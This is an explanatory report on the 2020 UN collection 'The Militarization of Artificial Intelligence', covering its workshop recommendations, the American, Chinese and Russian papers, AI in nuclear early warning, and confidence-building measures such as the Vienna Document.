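# "The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence" (2020): its proposals on military AI and their place in UN discussions

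## The 2019 workshop and what its participants recommended

*The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* is a collection of papers on how the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) through armed forces could affect international peace and security. It grew out of a two-day workshop at UN headquarters in New York in August 2019. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which supports governments in arms-control talks, convened the workshop with two American policy institutes, the Stanley Center for Peace and Security and the Stimson Center. The Swiss government funded the workshop. Experts from UN member states, companies, universities and research institutes took part. They did not negotiate an agreement, and the collection is not binding. UNODA calls it a "starting point for more robust dialogues".

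"Military AI" here means any use of AI by armed forces, including software that predicts engine failures, sorts drone footage, advises commanders or guides weapons. In 2019, governments at the UN were discussing only a small part of this range.

### Why the workshop looked beyond autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. UN texts call them "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. States discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. In 2019 the treaty's expert group recommended 11 guiding principles and agreed on a new two-year mandate. UNODA's yearbook overview of emerging weapons issues for that year also covers outer space, cyberspace, missiles and armed drones, but it mentions AI only in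 connection with the work on LAWS. The other relevant UN forum is the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee for disarmament and international security, which decides by vote.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres pressed for a wider discussion. On 24 May 2018 he announced *Securing Our Common Future: An Agenda for Disarmament*, a programme that ranges from nuclear arms to future weapon technologies. Its pages on AI mostly concern autonomous weapons, and in them he promises to support new measures, political or legally binding, that keep humans in control of the use of force at all times. But he also asks for "broader consideration" of the effects of AI and autonomy in other military systems, and he wants companies and universities to have a larger role in making policy.

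The workshop answered both requests. Its organisers called it "multistakeholder", the UN's word for a discussion that includes companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. The argument for this format is that private firms and universities develop most AI, mostly for civilian purposes, so a meeting of diplomats alone would lack the people who know how the systems work. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research organisation, notes in *How should militaries use AI?* that Google and other technology companies had already published principles ruling out AI for weapons.

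Switzerland provided funding, and the organisers also thank two officials of its foreign ministry for guidance throughout the project. In the Geneva talks, Switzerland was one of a handful of states in favour of a political declaration on autonomous weapons, a middle course between a ban and no new measure, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities CCW November 2019* (2020). Nothing in the collection argues for that option, so there is little reason to suspect that the funding influenced the result.

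In June 2026, about seven years after the experts' workshop, UN member states and nongovernmental organisations met under UN auspices for the first time to discuss AI in the military domain as a whole, as Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

### What the collection contains

The 32-page collection opens with a foreword by the three convening organisations and a summary of the workshop by Melanie Sisson of the Stimson Center. Jennifer Spindel, a political scientist at the University of New Hampshire, then introduces three papers that the organisers commissioned for the meeting, none of which is a statement of government policy. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote the American paper. The Chinese paper carries only the name of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, a nongovernmental body in Beijing,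 though Spindel credits it to Wu Jinhuai. Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center, a Russian policy institute, wrote the third.

The national papers repeatedly use two terms. "Strategic stability" means that no nuclear power has a serious incentive to strike first, even in a crisis. Kozyulin takes the idea from a joint American-Soviet statement of June 1990, which applied it only to those two countries. "Predelegation" means authorising a machine or a subordinate in advance to act once set conditions are met. For example, a commander who switches on a system that may fire at any incoming missile has predelegated the decision to fire.

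All three national papers are dated July 2019, the month before the workshop, but Kozyulin's endnotes cite material from October 2019, so at least his text changed afterwards. UNODA announced the finished collection on 3 June 2020. The UN library record, which lists it under Sisson, Spindel and colleagues (2019), dates it to August 2019, the month of the workshop, so some citations give 2019 and others 2020.

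### The risks that participants saw

Sisson's summary is the only record in the collection of what the participants themselves thought. She does not give the number of participants or attribute any view to a named person. The Stimson Center also published the summary separately, under a title that begins *Multistakeholder Perspectives on the Potential Benefits, Risks, and Governance Options*.

She discusses autonomous weapons only briefly, writing that they attract public attention because people can picture them and that they raise hard legal and ethical questions. The participants were also concerned about other dangers, most of which arise when software helps a person to decide. They distinguished "machine-assisted decision making" from "machine autonomy". A program that flags suspicious vehicles for an analyst is assisting a decision, but it would be autonomous if it acted on its own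 finding.

According to Sisson, militaries will probably use AI for both. Some will let it carry out entire decisions where people cannot keep up, as in cyberspace, or cannot be reached, as when communications have failed. This could give commanders more control over events or less, and the participants' worries about losing control build on one another.

AI makes it possible to build systems so complex that their operators cannot tell whether the systems are working as intended. Operators may then miss errors, whether accidental or caused by an enemy who has hacked the system or "poisoned" its training data with false examples. Sisson adds that designers can reduce this danger if they make transparency a priority.

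Opacity in turn encourages misplaced trust. People who cannot follow how a system reaches its output may stop trying and rely on it, and the more they do, the less likely they are to catch its mistakes.

A government that wants to decide faster than its rival, or fears that its rival will decide faster, also has a reason to act immediately on whatever the software has put together. Sisson links this pressure to automation bias, the known tendency of people to defer to a machine, including by dismissing information that contradicts it. Leaders may come to worry more about delay than about making a mistake. Combat could move too fast for any human to understand, in which case people would lose control of events and the fighting might become more destructive.

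Participants thought that militaries were likely to connect their systems, and that this would make malfunctions in command and control harder to identify. For example, if one program merges radar tracks, a second ranks the threats and a third drafts a response, a bad recommendation could have started in any of them. Participants also debated whether AI could be used effectively to hack or distort command structures, including the early-warning systems for nuclear weapons, but Sisson records no conclusion.

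All of these mechanisms are plausible, but the summary offers little evidence for them. Sisson describes no incidents or experiments, and her only endnote refers to the UN's development goals. The cases that would support the argument are in the national papers, especially Scharre's.

The participants worried less about lone actors than about states, on the ground that individuals could not use AI tools at large scale. That comfort lasts only as long as scale stays out of a small group's reach, and Sisson offers no argument that it will. Arms racing between states troubled the participants more, and she lists three harms from it:

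- Past arms races led governments to spend heavily, with poor priorities and much waste.
- Each side reads the other's new capabilities as a threat and responds in kind, so that both end up feeling less secure.
- Governments and companies are still finding out what military AI is good for. Competition at that stage rewards those who field systems quickly, perhaps without enough testing, and who hide their priorities and progress.

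The last of these is the most specific to AI, since the first two would also apply to conventional weapons such as battleships. A military that rushes an immature system into service takes on all the problems of opacity and trust described above, and secrecy keeps its rivals from knowing how unreliable the system is. This creates the fear of an unintended war.

### The benefits, and their conditions

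The participants did not want these risks to overshadow the benefits, and Sisson warns against alarmism. AI can take over jobs that are "dull, dirty, and dangerous", which spares soldiers' lives and frees people for work that needs some creativity. It can also cut costs in logistics and sensing. It might help peacekeeping by making the capacities and motives of armed groups and armies clearer to others, though Sisson does not explain how.

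Participants made their firmest claim about intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, where they said AI had already brought "remarkable and important enhancements". It helps militaries collect, store and analyse images and other data, including from places people cannot enter. It also gives decision makers more plentiful and more accurate information, which they can use to schedule maintenance or reduce harm to civilians.

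Better information about who is in a building protects civilians only if the commander uses it for that purpose and has time to check it. It is also the same machine-processed information that leaders were acting on too fast a few paragraphs earlier. Whether a given tool lowers or raises the danger depends on how a military uses it, and Sisson gives no figures for either effect.

### The recommendations

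The collection has no numbered list of recommendations. Sisson mentions most of the practical ones in passing, under the heading of benefits, without matching each to a risk. The table pairs each recommendation with the problem it would most directly address.

| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Support reported by Sisson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good practice in programming, shared across the industry | Errors that go unseen in complex systems | Participants advocated safety practices and norms; this is one of her examples |
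| Test protocols for both industry and government | Competitors who field systems before testing them properly | Another example of the same |
| Government openness about new AI-based capabilities | Secrecy and suspicion between rivals | Another example of the same |
| Training in international relations and policy for technologists | Designers who do not know the setting in which militaries will use their work | Agreement |
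| Training in the strengths and weaknesses of AI for officials and military personnel | Misplaced trust in machines | Agreement |
| Shared terms for industry, governments and international talks | Lack of accepted definitions, even for "autonomy" | A practical step towards better understanding |
| Companies in weapons-review committees | Reviewers without enough technical knowledge | Another practical step of the same kind |
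| The UN as a place for dialogue | Doubt about where to develop rules | General agreement |

Participants largely agreed that governments and the private sector would have to work together often and in depth, a broader point that underlay the first three proposals.

Training and a shared vocabulary are among the easier proposals to carry out, because they cost little and threaten no one's security. Test protocols are a more substantial proposal, but they specify only how to test a system. Someone still has to decide how well it must perform before a military may use it, and the participants set no such standard.

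Openness is the hardest recommendation to carry out, because governments would have to reveal what, by the participants' own account, competition gives them reason to hide. A state that discloses a new capability may reassure a rival, or it may show the rival what to copy or defeat. Sisson does not address this conflict. Openness of this kind is what diplomats call a confidence-building measure. Such measures, which include exchanging data and announcing exercises in advance, lower the risk of war by misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons.

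The participants proposed adding companies to the work of weapons-review committees. A weapons review is a state's legal check, before it fields a new weapon, that its forces can use the weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the 1949 Geneva Conventions sets out this duty. The 2018 agenda had already called for more openness about these reviews and for states to share their experience of them. Engineers could tell the lawyers where a system is likely to fail, but they may also work for the firm selling it, a conflict of interest that Sisson does not address. The proposal's reach is also limited, because a program that sorts images or drafts options for a commander may not count as a weapon and so might never be reviewed. Most of the participants' worries concerned software of this kind.

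### Where participants agreed, and what they left open

Sisson reports that participants unanimously believed that understanding and discussion of military AI outside the debate on LAWS were still "nascent and, indeed, underdeveloped". She reports general agreement that the UN offered useful places to talk and that reducing the risks would eventually take many approaches, including self-regulation, confidence-building measures and action between governments.

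"Some, though not all" of the participants doubted that current international law could govern every possible aspect of military AI. They argued that certain features of the technology, which Sisson does not name, might fit badly into existing rules such as international humanitarian law, which limits how parties to a conflict may fight, or that applying those rules might have unintended results. This is a modest doubt, since few bodies of law cover every possible aspect of their subject, yet some participants did not share it. The agreement on "many approaches" looks weaker given this disagreement, because a participant who thought existing law sufficient could accept it, and so could one who wanted a treaty.

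The list contains no limit on any weapon or use of AI and no requirement that a human make any particular decision, although Sisson begins by citing Guterres on the need for human control over weapons. Participants may not have proposed such measures, or Sisson may have left them out because they lacked support.

She also doesn't specify who should act. "Industry" is to develop good practice and "government" is to be more open, but she names no ministry, company or UN body to take the first step, and there are no deadlines. The wording is tentative too, since participants called for safety practices to be identified, which comes well before anyone adopts them. These limits are reasonable for a first conversation among people with no mandate to negotiate, and the organisers didn't claim to have achieved more. But they mean a government could endorse every item in the table without changing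 anything it does.

Sisson also does not explain how anyone would check compliance. If a government announced that it had tested a targeting system thoroughly, its rivals would have to take its word. Scharre raises this difficulty in his own paper, pointing out that AI systems are software, which outside observers cannot see the way they can see a warship or a missile.

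## How the American, Chinese and Russian papers see the problem

Scharre (2019), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, mostly explains how military AI could fail. He thinks armed forces can prevent many of these failures themselves, and he expects only limited help from treaties. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association is more concerned with gaps in the law. Vadim Kozyulin fears what a nuclear power will build once it believes it is losing the race.

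### Scharre's case against haste

Scharre describes AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine. He expects armed forces to use it almost everywhere and sees nothing "intrinsically concerning" in that, though he singles out autonomous weapons and nuclear operations as uses that could do harm. But he also compares AI with the industrialisation of war, and he attributes the tens of millions of deaths in two world wars to the combined effect of many inventions. If AI follows the same course, limits on a few uses will not address all of the danger.

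AI systems in 2019 could do very well in familiar conditions and then fail suddenly when something changed, a weakness Scharre calls brittleness. AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go at a superhuman level, reportedly played badly on a board of a different size. Conditions in war change all the time, and the enemy changes some of them on purpose, for example by feeding a system inputs designed to fool it.

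Armed forces lack the data to find such weaknesses through testing. The self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads by the time Scharre wrote, and was simulating another 10 million every day. Armies cannot test their systems in real combat during peacetime, so a system may pass every exercise and then fail in its first battle because the battlefield is slightly different.

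Scharre's argument about predelegation applies even to a machine that works perfectly. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American leaders decided to attack if the Soviets shot down a US reconnaissance plane over Cuba. When the Soviets shot one down, the Americans changed their minds, but an autonomous system with the same orders would have attacked. Scharre explains the change by projection bias, people's tendency to misjudge what they will want in a future situation.

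Some governments may want their threats to be this hard to withdraw, and the Cuban example will not persuade them. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of AI models in simulated nuclear crises, summarises the experimental work behind this idea as showing that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. An enemy who knows that nobody can call off the attack has more reason to believe the threat.

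Scharre thinks the common answer of letting machines advise and people decide is not enough, because of the automation bias that Sisson also describes. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British aircraft, killing both crew members, and then an American one, killing its pilot. Scharre writes that humans were "in the loop" and failed to stop either accident, but Spindel's introduction says the Patriot was in an automated mode, which can launch without human interaction. Her account might suggest putting a person into the decision, but in Scharre's account a person was already there. The two accounts are compatible if the operators could have vetoed a launch that the system had begun.

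Scharre also cites an experiment in which people followed a robot the wrong way through a smoke-filled building, even after someone had told them it was broken. A near miss from the spring of 2026 suggests that trained personnel can make similar mistakes. Katie Bo Lillis and Zachary Cohen describe it in a CNN story, which the website nuclear-news reposted as *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). An American analyst reported that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board, when officials looked more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

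Machines can also fail faster than anyone can respond. Scharre's evidence comes from stock trading, where algorithms act within microseconds. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the US stock market lost nearly 10 percent of its value in minutes. Two years later, a runaway algorithm at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, more than the company's assets (Scharre takes these figures from a blog post). Regulators now rely on circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly. More than 1,200 tripped on one day in 2015. Scharre wants armed forces to build their own circuit breakers so that two automated systems cannot start a "flash war".

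Scharre's analogy with stock trading is weakest on circuit breakers, as he partly admits. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but no authority can halt both sides' machines in a war. Each side must decide alone whether to stop its own, and whoever stops first may lose the engagement. Scharre does not specify what would trip a military circuit breaker or who could reset it.

Like the workshop participants, Scharre worries that rivalry will lead militaries to skip tests. He calls this a "race to the bottom on safety" but not an arms race, because states are not spending ever larger sums the way they once did on battleships.

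Besides circuit breakers, Scharre recommends better testing and human control over operations, with people and machines working as a team. He thinks states could agree to limit particular uses of AI, as they did with land mines, but he considers arms control over AI as a whole infeasible. He is most confident in safer engineering, because no military wants a weapon it cannot control. That reasoning works for a system that fails often, but militaries would be more tempted by one that wins nearly every engagement and fails disastrously in rare conditions, especially if a rival is about to field something similar.

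### The Chinese paper's legal questions

The Chinese association gives the fullest account of why a military would let machines fight at their own speed. It reports that in a simulated air battle in 2016, an F-15 flown by University of Cincinnati software defeated a human-piloted F-22 because the software could react 250 times faster than the human brain. The association expects people to depend on autonomous systems in cyberspace and electronic warfare. It says that once hypersonic missiles and large drone swarms arrive, fighting between machines "might be the only way out". It also says that soldiers remain the ultimate decision makers and that the biggest challenge is to ensure they can take over at any time, but it does not explain how they could do so in a fight too fast for people to follow.

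The association doubts that arms control can help. In its view, nobody can ban a country from using AI any more than from using electricity. It also considers relations between the major powers too poor for an algorithm-control agreement like the Cold War arms treaties.

The paper also expresses doubt about uniform ethical guidelines, quoting Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Governments, companies and other bodies had already issued more than 40 sets of guidelines, and Zeng found that none covered more than 65 percent of the others. He considered a single set unnecessary and hard to implement across different cultures, and he wanted countries to coordinate their standards instead.

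On law the association is far more insistent. It writes that a legal framework for the military use of AI is "urgently needed", and it raises questions that the framework would have to answer, including these:

- What is an autonomous weapon, and how does its autonomy differ from that of a mine, a drone or a missile?
- Do the principles of humanitarian law apply to AI weapons, such as the duty to distinguish civilian from military targets and the ban on excessive attacks? Do these weapons also need rules of their own?
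- Who is accountable for the damage: the weapon itself, its manufacturer or its user? If the weapon violates another country's sovereignty, is the state that sent it responsible?
- How can anyone tell that an attack is imminent, and at what point may a state use force in self-defence?
- How can states guarantee human judgement and control? Should a commander have to activate a machine because it responds faster than a person?

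The association answers few of these questions. It states that international law applies to AI, which partly answers the second but leaves open how a program should weigh civilian deaths against a military gain.

Spindel, who attributes the paper to Wu Jinhuai, calls him "more skeptical" than the other two authors, who suggest more research into governance and treaties. That fits the passages on algorithms and ethics but is misleading about the paper as a whole. Its call for a legal framework is more urgent than anything in Scharre's paper, and it ends by endorsing UN leadership. The paper also claims that AI might predict the outcome of wars more accurately. Spindel infers that nations would then fight only when they expected to win, which could mean fewer wars. The Chinese text doesn't draw that conclusion, and a confident forecast of victory could just as well lead a nation to start a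 war.

### Kozyulin on states that fall behind

Kozyulin criticizes his own country. He writes that Russian arms makers treat autonomous weapons as a technical task and postpone the moral questions, and that Russian civil society pays little attention to human control. His main argument, however, is about the nuclear balance.

Deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the weapons a country could still use to retaliate after an enemy's first attack. Kozyulin thinks AI could make them less dependable. American missile defences can already aim and launch automatically, and as they improve, Russians increasingly doubt official assurances that these systems don't threaten Russia's deterrent. Fleets of unmanned vessels such as the US Navy's Sea Hunter could find and follow the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Better targeting could let an attacker destroy command posts with low-yield nuclear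 bombs or even conventional weapons.

A country that cannot match such systems will look for another way to threaten its rivals, which Kozyulin calls a "loser strategy". Russia cannot compete on money, and he quotes Vladimir Putin comparing about $48 billion in Russian defence spending with more than $700 billion in the United States. Kozyulin counts Poseidon among the dangerous responses that such rivalry produces. This nuclear-powered underwater drone could carry a warhead of up to 100 megatons to enemy ports and coastal cities. He doesn't show that foreign AI led Russia to build it, so the example illustrates the pattern but doesn't prove that AI will provoke the same response. He proposes that states exchange data on new unmanned weapons and give advance notice of certain military activities.

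Later research suggests that smaller nuclear powers are at greater risk than Russia. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) expect the key second-strike forces of technologically advanced states to remain able to survive a first strike in the near term, because an attacker would still have to destroy many hardened and dispersed targets. Smaller arsenals, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

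Not everyone is confident that submarines will stay hidden, though. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, that treats AI-assisted submarine tracking as a reason to build mobile land-based missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that AI-based intelligence may make nuclear submarines and missiles much easier to locate. Spindel adds that perception alone can be destabilising, since a government that wrongly believes its submarines are visible still has a reason to fire early.

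Other authors have since described responses much like those Kozyulin feared. Sethi, in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, expects some states to adopt riskier, asymmetric postures to avoid losing their forces. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Such a state would be predelegating the decision to use nuclear weapons because it lacked a better deterrent.

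### Does AI in early warning give leaders more time?

Spindel reports that the authors agree AI is promising for nuclear early warning. A missile can reach its target in as little as eight minutes, so faster processing of sensor data could leave leaders more time to decide.

The three papers do not show this agreement. The Chinese paper never discusses nuclear early warning. Kozyulin writes that letting AI assess and respond to threats would increase the risk of unintended conflict. He also fears that as weapons get faster and leave less time for assessment, militaries may hand this job to AI without deciding to, in a "purely technical unwitting" transfer.

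Scharre's support is conditional. In the 1980s, the Soviet programme Operation RYaN tried to predict a surprise American attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. Scharre writes that AI could be stabilising if it gave accurate warning of this kind, since nobody would attempt a surprise attack that could not succeed. But he objects that surprise attacks are too rare to provide enough data to know which signs matter. Spindel cites Scharre on the benefit but leaves out this objection.

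Spindel and Scharre both discuss the false alarm of September 1983, when the Soviet satellite system Oko reported five incoming American missiles. It had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the system was malfunctioning, because five missiles seemed too few to begin a nuclear war. Spindel suggests that an AI system might also have flagged the number as odd. Scharre worries that an officer with a more complex and opaque system would trust it.

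AI could plausibly have helped with part of Petrov's problem. Telling a rocket from sunlight is a question of physics, and decades of missile tests provide examples to learn from. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to rule out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also recognise a faulty sensor. But Petrov was reasoning about what an attacker would plausibly do, and there are few examples of that to learn from. SIPRI's Chernavskikh and Palayer likewise say that AI may excel at predictions based on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, but fail when it has to infer intentions.

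Even accurate detection does not guarantee more time. Chatham House says in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) that AI could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it can extend decision-making time. Early warning can save minutes once a missile is in the air, but AI in the rest of the armed forces may speed up the crisis that leads to the launch. Slovic and Lin add in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that AI could overwhelm leaders with information. Isabelle Williams warns in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that decision times could shrink until people have to rely on AI to keep up.

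The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows how little time AI may be able to save. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles, and an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that his country had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming one carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use AI to respond faster. But even if AI assessed a missile instantly, Pakistan's leaders would have less than a minute to question the assessment.

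Spindel's optimism is therefore best supported for sorting sensor data about long-range missiles. That task may be hard to keep separate from other military uses of AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an American strategy to connect forces across all domains, with AI helping commanders make sense of incoming information. The strategy also aims to bring nuclear command and control into the same network.

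### Two premises that have dated

AI systems are no longer limited, as Scharre wrote they were, to the specific tasks for which people had programmed or trained them. General-purpose models now handle a wide range of tasks, and Williams reports that governments are adopting systems that can plan, adapt and act with little human control. Researchers also examine general-purpose models' judgement on nuclear strategy, as in the *Nuclear Decisionmaking Benchmark* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

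A general-purpose model can cope with many changes that would have made a narrow one fail, so this part of the brittleness argument has weakened. The argument about overtrust has become stronger because, as Chernavskikh and Palayer note, operators may easily overestimate a system that converses naturally and seems able to do many things. An analyst is more likely to ask a chatbot what a ship is carrying than to ask a program that can only sort photographs.

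The claim that armed forces have little or no wartime data also needs revision. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists many AI-enabled systems already in service. One is the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target and reportedly uses AI to find it. Kozyulin described it in 2019 as a new product, and Russia has since used it widely in Ukraine. Forces that use such weapons in combat can record how they perform against a real enemy, which was impossible when Scharre wrote.

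That experience may not transfer well. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a system validated only in temperate European conditions may underperform in the tropics or East Asia, even if its training data included those regions. They also find that modern AI is harder to validate in peacetime than conventional weapons. A navy preparing for war in the Pacific still faces much of the problem Scharre described.

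His premise still applies to nuclear decisions almost unchanged. Su and colleagues point out that large data sets can accumulate in other domains, but there have been only a few nuclear crises for a model to learn from.

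## Would openness between militaries reduce the risk?

The workshop's participants wanted governments to be more open about new military AI, but Sisson does not specify in the summary what they should disclose. Two of the national papers are just as vague, and only Kozyulin describes what states would do. The Chinese association writes only that countries can use confidence-building measures and exercise self-restraint. Scharre thinks such measures could prevent accidents that arise from miscalculation or misunderstanding, and in an endnote he cites a 2013 UN expert report on outer space as an example.

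### Kozyulin's four proposals

At the end of his paper in the UNODA collection, Kozyulin writes that nobody can stop the development of military AI and that it clearly needs international regulation. He makes four proposals:

1. Experts should define "military artificial intelligence". In Kozyulin's view it is not a new type of weapon. It improves known types by giving them autonomy, better sensors and reliable communications.
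2. Where AI improves a known type of weapon, states might apply the traditional measures of transparency and confidence-building.
3. States could publish data on new unmanned systems in their air, land, sea and underwater arsenals. The Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness, already requires this for some conventional weapons.
4. States could include data on demonstrations of new remote-controlled and autonomous weapons, and give advance notice of certain military activities.

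The other proposals depend on how military AI is defined. If AI only improves tanks, aircraft and submarines, states can add entries to the weapons lists that some of them already exchange. But a program that ranks threats for a commander would not appear on such a list, because it is not part of any one weapon. Software of this kind worried the workshop's participants most.

Kozyulin also proposes that states report systems that can operate unmanned, whether or not they use AI. This would include a drone that a pilot steers by radio but exclude a crewed ship whose software picks the targets.

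### How the Vienna Document works, and who still observes it

The Vienna Document, which dates from 1990, is a political commitment rather than a treaty, adopted by the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russia and the United States. Its main tools, according to the OSCE's *Key documents*, are a yearly exchange of military information, advance notice and observation of major activities, inspections, and contacts between armed forces. States send their data and notices over a dedicated communications network, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

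A state must announce an exercise at least 42 days ahead if it will involve 9,000 troops or 250 battle tanks, among other thresholds. At 13,000 troops, it must also invite observers. A state that deploys a new type of major weapon must demonstrate it to the others. If one state sees unusual activity by another's forces, it can ask for an explanation, and the other has 48 hours to reply. The system helps states notice unexpected activity by letting them compare what their neighbours do with what they knew to expect.

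The current text dates from 2011, although the OSCE set up a procedure that year for updating it every five years. According to the German Federal Foreign Office, Germany and 33 co-sponsors submitted a modernisation package in 2019, which Russia rejected. Russia suspended its participation in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and abandoned the document permanently that March, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

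Most other members still share military data. By February 2023, 50 countries had supplied theirs, four of them late, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023). Armenia and Azerbaijan take only a limited part. Russia blames Ukraine for the breakdown. In a statement to the OSCE (June 2025), its delegation accused Ukraine of violating some 20 provisions in 2014 and later withholding data.

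In 2021, before the war, Ukraine used the document to ask Russia to explain military activity near Ukraine's borders, and Russia answered that it was "not obliged" to do so. Openness rules are meant to prevent wars that neither side wants. They cannot stop a government that has decided to attack, but Ukraine could at least treat the refusal as a warning.

Even if the Vienna Document were working well, it would be a narrow model for Kozyulin's plan. It applies to Europe and the adjoining sea and airspace, and its weapons lists leave out warships. Kozyulin wants data from around the world, including on underwater systems.

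### An illustration: notice of a drone-swarm exercise

In an invented example, a state tells its neighbour six weeks ahead that 150 soldiers will fly 300 armed drones, without live ammunition, for five days at a training range 60 kilometres from their border. The notice includes a telephone number for questions.

The neighbour learns the date, place, size and stated purpose of the exercise. When hundreds of drones take off on the first morning, the neighbour's radar operators have an explanation other than an attack. If 900 appear, or if the flights move towards the border, the neighbour knows that the exercise differs from the plan and can call to ask why.

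It doesn't learn whether a person approves each target or the swarm selects targets automatically. It also doesn't learn whether the drones land, fly home or continue the attack when they lose their radio link. Even an observer at the range might see the same flight in every case. The state could also load different software the next day without changing anything visible.

Under the present thresholds, the state would not have to announce this exercise, because 150 soldiers without tanks are far below the limits. A useful rule might instead count the drones that fly under shared control. Graef (2025), writing for the European Leadership Network, recommends that the OSCE reassess its rules on notice and observation, and names drones and long-range precision strikes as new challenges.

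A notice like this has some value even though it reveals nothing about the software. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a state that sends drones with AI navigation to gather intelligence along its border. He argues that the neighbours may care more about why the drones are there than about how well the software works. That is convincing in peacetime, but in a crisis the neighbours would badly want to know how the drones will behave if jammed.

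### Can anyone verify software?

Two drones that look identical may differ in their code, so inspectors cannot judge them by sight as they can ships or missiles. Scharre accepts that this makes trust hard, but argues that states may find sufficient verification "through other means or on some aspects" of AI. He gives no example in the collection.

He offered one later, with the political scientist Michael Horowitz, in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Other states can observe how a drone behaves even if they cannot read its code. If states agree to keep autonomous vehicles out of a demilitarised zone, anyone with radar can check whether they comply. They also propose that states keep a crew aboard any nuclear-armed aircraft or submarine. Inspectors could in principle confirm this by looking inside.

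Watching how drones behave gives weaker evidence of compliance when the rule is about firing. Suppose states promise that their drones will shoot only after being shot at. A drone may go through many peaceful encounters without firing and still have a wartime setting that no outsider has seen. The first clear violation would be the kind of incident the rule was meant to prevent.

Access to the code might not show how a system will behave either. Miotto cites research that casts doubt on whether anyone can reliably test that military AI behaves as its designers intended. So a government could give an honest assurance about its own system and be wrong. This is a good reason to prefer measures on where a military uses its machines, and how many, over promises about what the software will do.

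### Openness can expose weaknesses

Miotto thinks states with advanced military AI are unlikely to admit its limits or biases to their adversaries, because this could reveal gaps in their defences. In the swarm exercise, the state could reassure its neighbour by explaining that the drones fly home when they lose their radio link, but this would also tell the neighbour that a jammer is enough to defeat them.

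Horowitz and Scharre raise a related problem with sharing methods for testing AI. A rival that learns to test properly will have fewer accidents, but it will also field better weapons. They leave open which is the greater danger. The answer probably depends on the system. Almost everyone gains if a rival's missile-warning software is reliable, but few governments would want to improve an enemy's attack drones.

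Miotto proposes that militaries show their hardware and keep the software secret. An army could demonstrate an armoured vehicle that finds its own way around obstacles, but withhold the algorithm and training data. He thinks states may do this willingly, since it shows off their progress. But a state that wants to show off will choose a system that works, so its rivals will learn little about how its AI fails. An impressive demonstration may also convince a weaker rival that it is falling behind, which Kozyulin fears will lead states to build more dangerous weapons.

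### How others developed the idea

Horowitz and Scharre list 13 possible measures as preliminary ideas for study, without specifically advocating them. The more general ones include talks between academics, talks between armed forces, and a code of conduct. The table gives six of the more specific measures.

| Measure | What states would do | Drawback that Horowitz and Scharre identify |
| --- | --- | --- |
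| Autonomous incidents agreement | Set rules for how unmanned vehicles behave near other countries' forces | States may gain by breaking the rules, as they did with submarines in the First World War |
| Marking | Use paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous a vehicle is | Markings can deceive, and other forces may misunderstand honest ones |
| Off-limits areas | Keep autonomous systems out of certain regions | Staying away from disputed territory can look like giving up a claim to it |
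| Openness about testing | Publish testing procedures but not technical capabilities | Rivals may learn to build more effective systems |
| Human control of nuclear launches | Rule out any automatic trigger | Some states may want automatic retaliation in case an enemy kills their leaders |
| Crews on nuclear launch platforms | Forgo unmanned bombers and submarines with nuclear arms | Some states may see unmanned platforms as vital for retaliation |

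The incidents agreement is the most promising of these, because it has a precedent and concerns behaviour that others can see. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres between their ships and set up regular consultations, without requiring either navy to reveal how its ships worked. Horowitz and Scharre add that a country could begin alone by announcing that its unmanned vehicles will fire only in self-defence.

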